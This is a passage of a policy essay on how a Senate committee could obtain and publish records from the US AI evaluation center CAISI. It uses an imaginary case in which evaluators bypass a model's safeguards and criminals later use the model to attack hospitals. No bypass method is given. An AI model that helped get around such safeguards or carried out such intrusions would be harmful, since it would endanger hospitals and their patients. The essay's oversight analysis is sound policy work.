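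Blumenthal is the senior Democrat on the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which investigated the London Whale trades, so he could become its chair.

### An imaginary request

Suppose that in the spring of 2027 an imaginary company, Alder, gives CAISI access to its new model, Rook, before release. CAISI's evaluators conclude that Rook can break into a typical mid-sized company's network without human help. One of them emails her manager that she got around the model's safeguards in an afternoon. Alder promises a fix, nobody at CAISI checks it, and the company releases Rook in June. In September, criminals use it to shut down several hospitals. A Senate committee then asks for CAISI's unpublished evaluation, the evaluators' emails and Alder's replies.

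Other organizations hold related records. Alder paid a private evaluator, Marlow, to study Rook and filed an incident report with California's Office of Emergency Services. The UK AI Security Institute also tested the model and exchanged results with CAISI.

#### CAISI

A congressional committee could subpoena CAISI, which could not rely on the exemptions in public records law to withhold its findings. CAISI's lawyers might cite the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal companies' secrets without legal authority. Unlike the law on bank examiners, that act has no express exception for Congress. The committee would reply, probably correctly, that its subpoena provides the legal authority.

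Executive privilege could be a bigger obstacle than for bank records, because CAISI's findings are more likely to reach the White House. If the president's immediate advisers had asked for the evaluation of Rook, the president could claim it was advice to him. That claim would be much weaker for a report CAISI had written for its own purposes and forwarded later, and weaker still for emails between an evaluator and her manager. The administration could also classify the technical parts. Senators could still read them, but their staff would need clearances, and the committee could not simply publish them.

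If the administration refused outright, the committee would struggle, as usual, to find a prosecutor or a court to enforce the subpoena. But Congress funds CAISI, which it does not do for the OCC. The center also wants a firmer legal footing. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to put it into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Senators could make access to the findings a condition of their support. Cutting CAISI's budget as punishment would be a poor idea because the center would then test fewer models.

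#### Alder

The committee might get Alder's replies faster by going directly to the company. It could subpoena the chief executive, and the Senate could ask a court to enforce the subpoena. Neither commercial secrecy nor Alder's agreement with CAISI would entitle the company to withhold a document, although commercial secrecy is a reason to negotiate how senators read it. The committee and Alder would probably also negotiate over any legal advice in the file.

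Alder may also have the version of the evaluation that CAISI sent it, but it would not have the evaluators' internal emails. The committee could therefore learn from Alder that the company had promised a fix, but not why nobody at CAISI checked.

The White House might try to stop Alder from cooperating. In the third quarter of 2026, Justice Department lawyers wrote that certain presidential communications with private parties could be shielded from Congress, according to Morrison Foerster. Their argument might cover a conversation between Alder's chief executive and the president, but applying it to routine messages between Alder's engineers and CAISI would be hard to justify.

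#### Marlow

The committee could also subpoena Marlow if it is an American organization, and Marlow's confidentiality contract with Alder would not be a valid reason to refuse. But Marlow may not have much to hand over. If its researchers worked on Alder's laptops, as METR's do on Anthropic's, most of their notes could be on machines that Alder controls. Alder may also have refused some of their requests, as Hawley suspected had happened to OpenAI's auditors. The committee should ask Marlow for a list of what it requested and did not receive, then question Alder about it.

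#### The state office

California's office may share Alder's incident report with the federal government, but it has less freedom to share Alder's summaries of the risks from models that the company uses internally. The statute for enforcing Senate subpoenas covers bodies acting under state authority, so the Senate could probably subpoena both. California could object that Congress has no authority to supervise a state agency, an argument that courts have rarely had to decide. Congress could more simply get the summaries from Alder, which wrote them.

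Law enforcement files are another possible source. California's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026), and the Federal Trade Commission has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). If either had opened a case on Alder, the committee could ask for copies of the files. The attorney general would probably refuse while the case was open. If the committee asked the FTC for material that Alder had marked as confidential, the FTC would have to notify Alder immediately.

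#### The British institute

The committee can request results from the UK AI Security Institute but can't compel it to provide them, because it is part of a foreign government. The committee can also subpoena the copies of British results in CAISI's and Alder's files, but CAISI would object that the institute had shared them in confidence and might stop sharing results. A judge accepted a similar argument about foreign regulators in the HSBC case, but that case involved a journalist's request for publication. The argument is weaker against senators who agree to read the results privately.

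### What should the committee publish?

The evaluation and emails contain four kinds of information, and no single rule suits them all.

The evaluators' overall judgment, that Rook can break into networks unaided, is worth publishing. Hospitals and other businesses need it to decide how strongly to defend themselves, and customers need it to decide whether to trust Alder. Both groups have few independent sources for this information. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims about AI still depend entirely on companies' own evaluations or on vendors the companies choose.

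Publication could harm Alder's sales and might direct criminals to a capable model. Readers might also assume that one laboratory test proves what Rook can do everywhere. To address these risks, the committee can publish the evaluators' confidence and the test conditions along with the judgment, and give Alder a few weeks to respond and repair its safeguards. The delay needs a fixed end, or Alder could prolong it by never finishing the repair. After the hospital attacks, there would be little reason for any delay, since criminals would already know about Rook.

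*Commercial secrets*, such as two pages on how Alder trained Rook, usually have little public value. A competitor could copy the method, and if it made models much more capable, publishing it could speed up the whole industry. This material is suited to redaction. Senators could read the redacted passages at CAISI's offices to check that Alder had not labeled something embarrassing as a secret. For example, the number of days Alder spent on safety testing might be commercially sensitive, but the public has a much stronger interest in it than in the training method.

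*Technical detail that could help an attacker* needs the most protection. The evaluation might include the commands Rook used to enter a network, or the words that got around its safeguards. An outside expert could use these to check CAISI's work, but most readers would gain nothing from them. The committee could publish a plain description of the weakness and whether Alder has fixed it. A few senators and technically trained staff should inspect the technical detail without taking copies.

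Without copies, though, the committee would find it harder to prove anything CAISI disputed. CAISI could keep a sealed copy that neither it nor Alder may alter, so that the committee can return to the exact text.

Delay works for some of these details. Once software makers have patched a flaw and customers have installed the patch, the commands that exploited it are mostly of historical interest. Delay wouldn't work for instructions on making a biological weapon, which could be just as dangerous ten years later.

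The committee most needs to publish *evidence that the government missed a warning*, which in this case is the evaluator's email and whatever her manager did next. Release would embarrass CAISI and might make its staff more guarded, but neither the committee nor voters can judge the agency without the exchange. The committee could remove the names of junior staff and anything that explains how the evaluator got around the safeguards. It should also let the manager respond, because there may be a good explanation, such as a later test that the emails don't mention.

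CAISI should not make the final decision on these redactions. Disclosing the exact sentence about the safeguards might be dangerous, but an official could also use security as a pretext to black out the email's date, which would show how long the agency had to act.

### How far does the comparison with banks hold?

The London Whale records were mostly out of date by the time the subcommittee printed them. A trader in March 2013 could gain little from knowing how large JPMorgan's positions had been a year earlier. But a method of getting around an AI model's safeguards may still work a year later, and may work on other companies' models too. If Alder had let anyone download Rook, it could not fix the copies people already had.

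Commercial secrets can lose their value much faster. If one secrecy period covered a whole file, it could therefore last too long for Alder's training method and end too soon for an attack method.

AI also has no good equivalent of a bank run. Depositors who withdraw their money because they hear that a bank is weak make it weaker, but customers who stop using Rook because they hear that it is dangerous do not make it more dangerous, though they might ruin Alder. The argument that disclosure can cause the failure it describes is therefore much weaker for AI, at least for the overall judgment.

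The most troubling difference concerns access. JPMorgan had no right to withhold its daily figures from the OCC when it stopped sending them in August 2011, and it soon resumed. Alder, however, could decline to lend CAISI its next model, so a committee that published CAISI's findings about Rook might leave the government knowing less about Rook's successor.

Refusing to be tested would also hurt Alder. Government agencies might be reluctant to buy an untested model, and senators who wanted compulsory testing would have a good example to cite. It's hard to know how often companies would refuse anyway, because the government has not yet faced this problem in public. The danger that they would refuse seems a better argument for compulsory testing than for keeping records from Congress. Until testing is compulsory, though, a sensible chairman would consider that danger when deciding what to publish.

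### The case for strong access

Only an outsider can be relied on to expose a regulator that is failing or has grown too close to the companies it examines. CAISI depends on developers' goodwill for access to their models, so it has a reason to be lenient with those companies. If it also reports informally to the White House, it has a reason to avoid embarrassing the president. An evaluator who thought her managers had ignored a warning could complain internally, but the complaint might go to the people at fault.

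Blumenthal and Hawley think Congress needs to see more, as do many advocacy groups. In a September 2026 letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen told Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers have "any meaningful insight into what these models can do". The groups asked for binding standards and compulsory independent audits. Their complaint also supports congressional access, because someone has to check whether the auditors and the regulator are doing their jobs.

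A critic could reply that the outsider doesn't have to be a politician. The Government Accountability Office could read the whole file on Rook and publish its conclusions, as it did after the bank failures of 2023. A clearinghouse proposed by the Federation of American Scientists would accredit and fund independent evaluators, which might make lenient evaluations less likely.

These are good alternatives, and a committee would often do well to ask the GAO first. But readers of a GAO report can't see the evidence behind it, and a watchdog may choose to publish little, as the Federal Reserve's inspector general did in 2014. A clearinghouse would help produce honest evaluations, but it couldn't by itself show why CAISI had ignored one. If the GAO said that CAISI had missed a warning and CAISI denied it, the emails would be the best way to settle the matter.

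### The case against it

Companies worry mainly about leaks. Morrison Foerster tells its clients to assume that anything they give Congress will become public, since committees control their own records and can release them. A foreign intelligence service would also want Alder's secrets, and might find a Senate office easier to break into than Alder.

Careful handling reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. If senators read the most dangerous pages on CAISI's premises, there are no new copies to steal, but a reader could still describe what she had seen. That risk may justify letting only two or three people read instructions for making a weapon, but it doesn't justify withholding an email about a missed warning.

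Partisan use is a more awkward problem. In 2027 Democratic chairs will be investigating a Republican administration, and one of them could quote an alarming email and leave out the reassuring reply. A Republican chair could later do the same to a Democratic administration. The subcommittee's practice of giving both parties' staff the same records helps protect against this, because the minority can object to a misleading quotation and publish the missing context. It may also help that the parties are not yet neatly divided over AI. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) described the inquiries into the Hugging Face incident as a sign of growing concern in Washington, and Hendrix and Jackson list several Republicans among those demanding answers about Nvidia.

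The remaining objection is that evaluators and companies would put less in writing. Banks' trade groups and regulators have long argued this about examinations, and it is probably truer of AI testing while companies take part voluntarily. Alder's engineers might explain a weakness by telephone and never confirm it in writing. A rule requiring CAISI to record important conversations would help. Telling companies in advance which kinds of information a committee may publish would also help, because they now have to plan for the most damaging disclosure.

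### What could Congress settle in advance?

Bargaining over each document is slow and favors whichever side minds delay less. Congress could settle many of the terms in advance by statute. The periods in the table are only examples.

| Subject | Possible term | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Access | CAISI must give an authorized committee any evaluation it requests within 30 days | The president could still claim executive privilege |
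| Readers | The chair and the ranking minority member get access on the same day, with a few technical staff | Few congressional staff can judge a complex test |
| Notice | The developer has ten days to suggest redactions but can't block access | It may use the time to lobby |
| Redactions | CAISI records a reason for each one, and an independent reviewer settles disputes | Someone has to choose and pay the reviewer |
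| Attack methods | Readers inspect them on site, and CAISI keeps a sealed reference copy | The committee can't easily consult outside experts |
| Expiry | Commercial redactions lapse after two years unless the reviewer renews them; attack methods have no fixed date | Nobody can be sure when a method has become harmless |
| Lawsuits | Giving a document to a committee does not end its protection in court | People whom the product has harmed may find it harder to get evidence |
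| Participation | Developers of the most capable models must submit them for testing | The government would hold far more that is worth stealing |

Several of these terms have precedents in bank law, the FTC's duty to notify companies, and California's rules on redaction. The independent reviewer would be newer and may be the most useful addition, because both the agency and the company could have something to hide.

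A statute would do much less to control what a committee does with the records once it has them, because a developer could not count on a court to enforce a promise of secrecy. If Congress wants the limits on disclosing attack methods to bind its own members, it should also put them in the House and Senate rules, with penalties for violations.

Lawmakers could most obviously add the other terms to the bill to put CAISI into law or to Hawley and Blumenthal's bill for compulsory testing at the Energy Department. Hawley and Blumenthal were seeking a vote on their bill in September 2026, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Either bill would have to be reintroduced if it does not pass before January. Morrison Foerster thinks comprehensive AI legislation is unlikely in the next Congress, and expects hearings and other oversight requests instead.

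Without a statute, a committee could still negotiate similar terms with CAISI and the main developers before the next incident. The agreement would not bind a later chair, and the White House could order CAISI to abandon it. But it would at least save the two sides from working out how to handle an attack method while hospitals were still offline.
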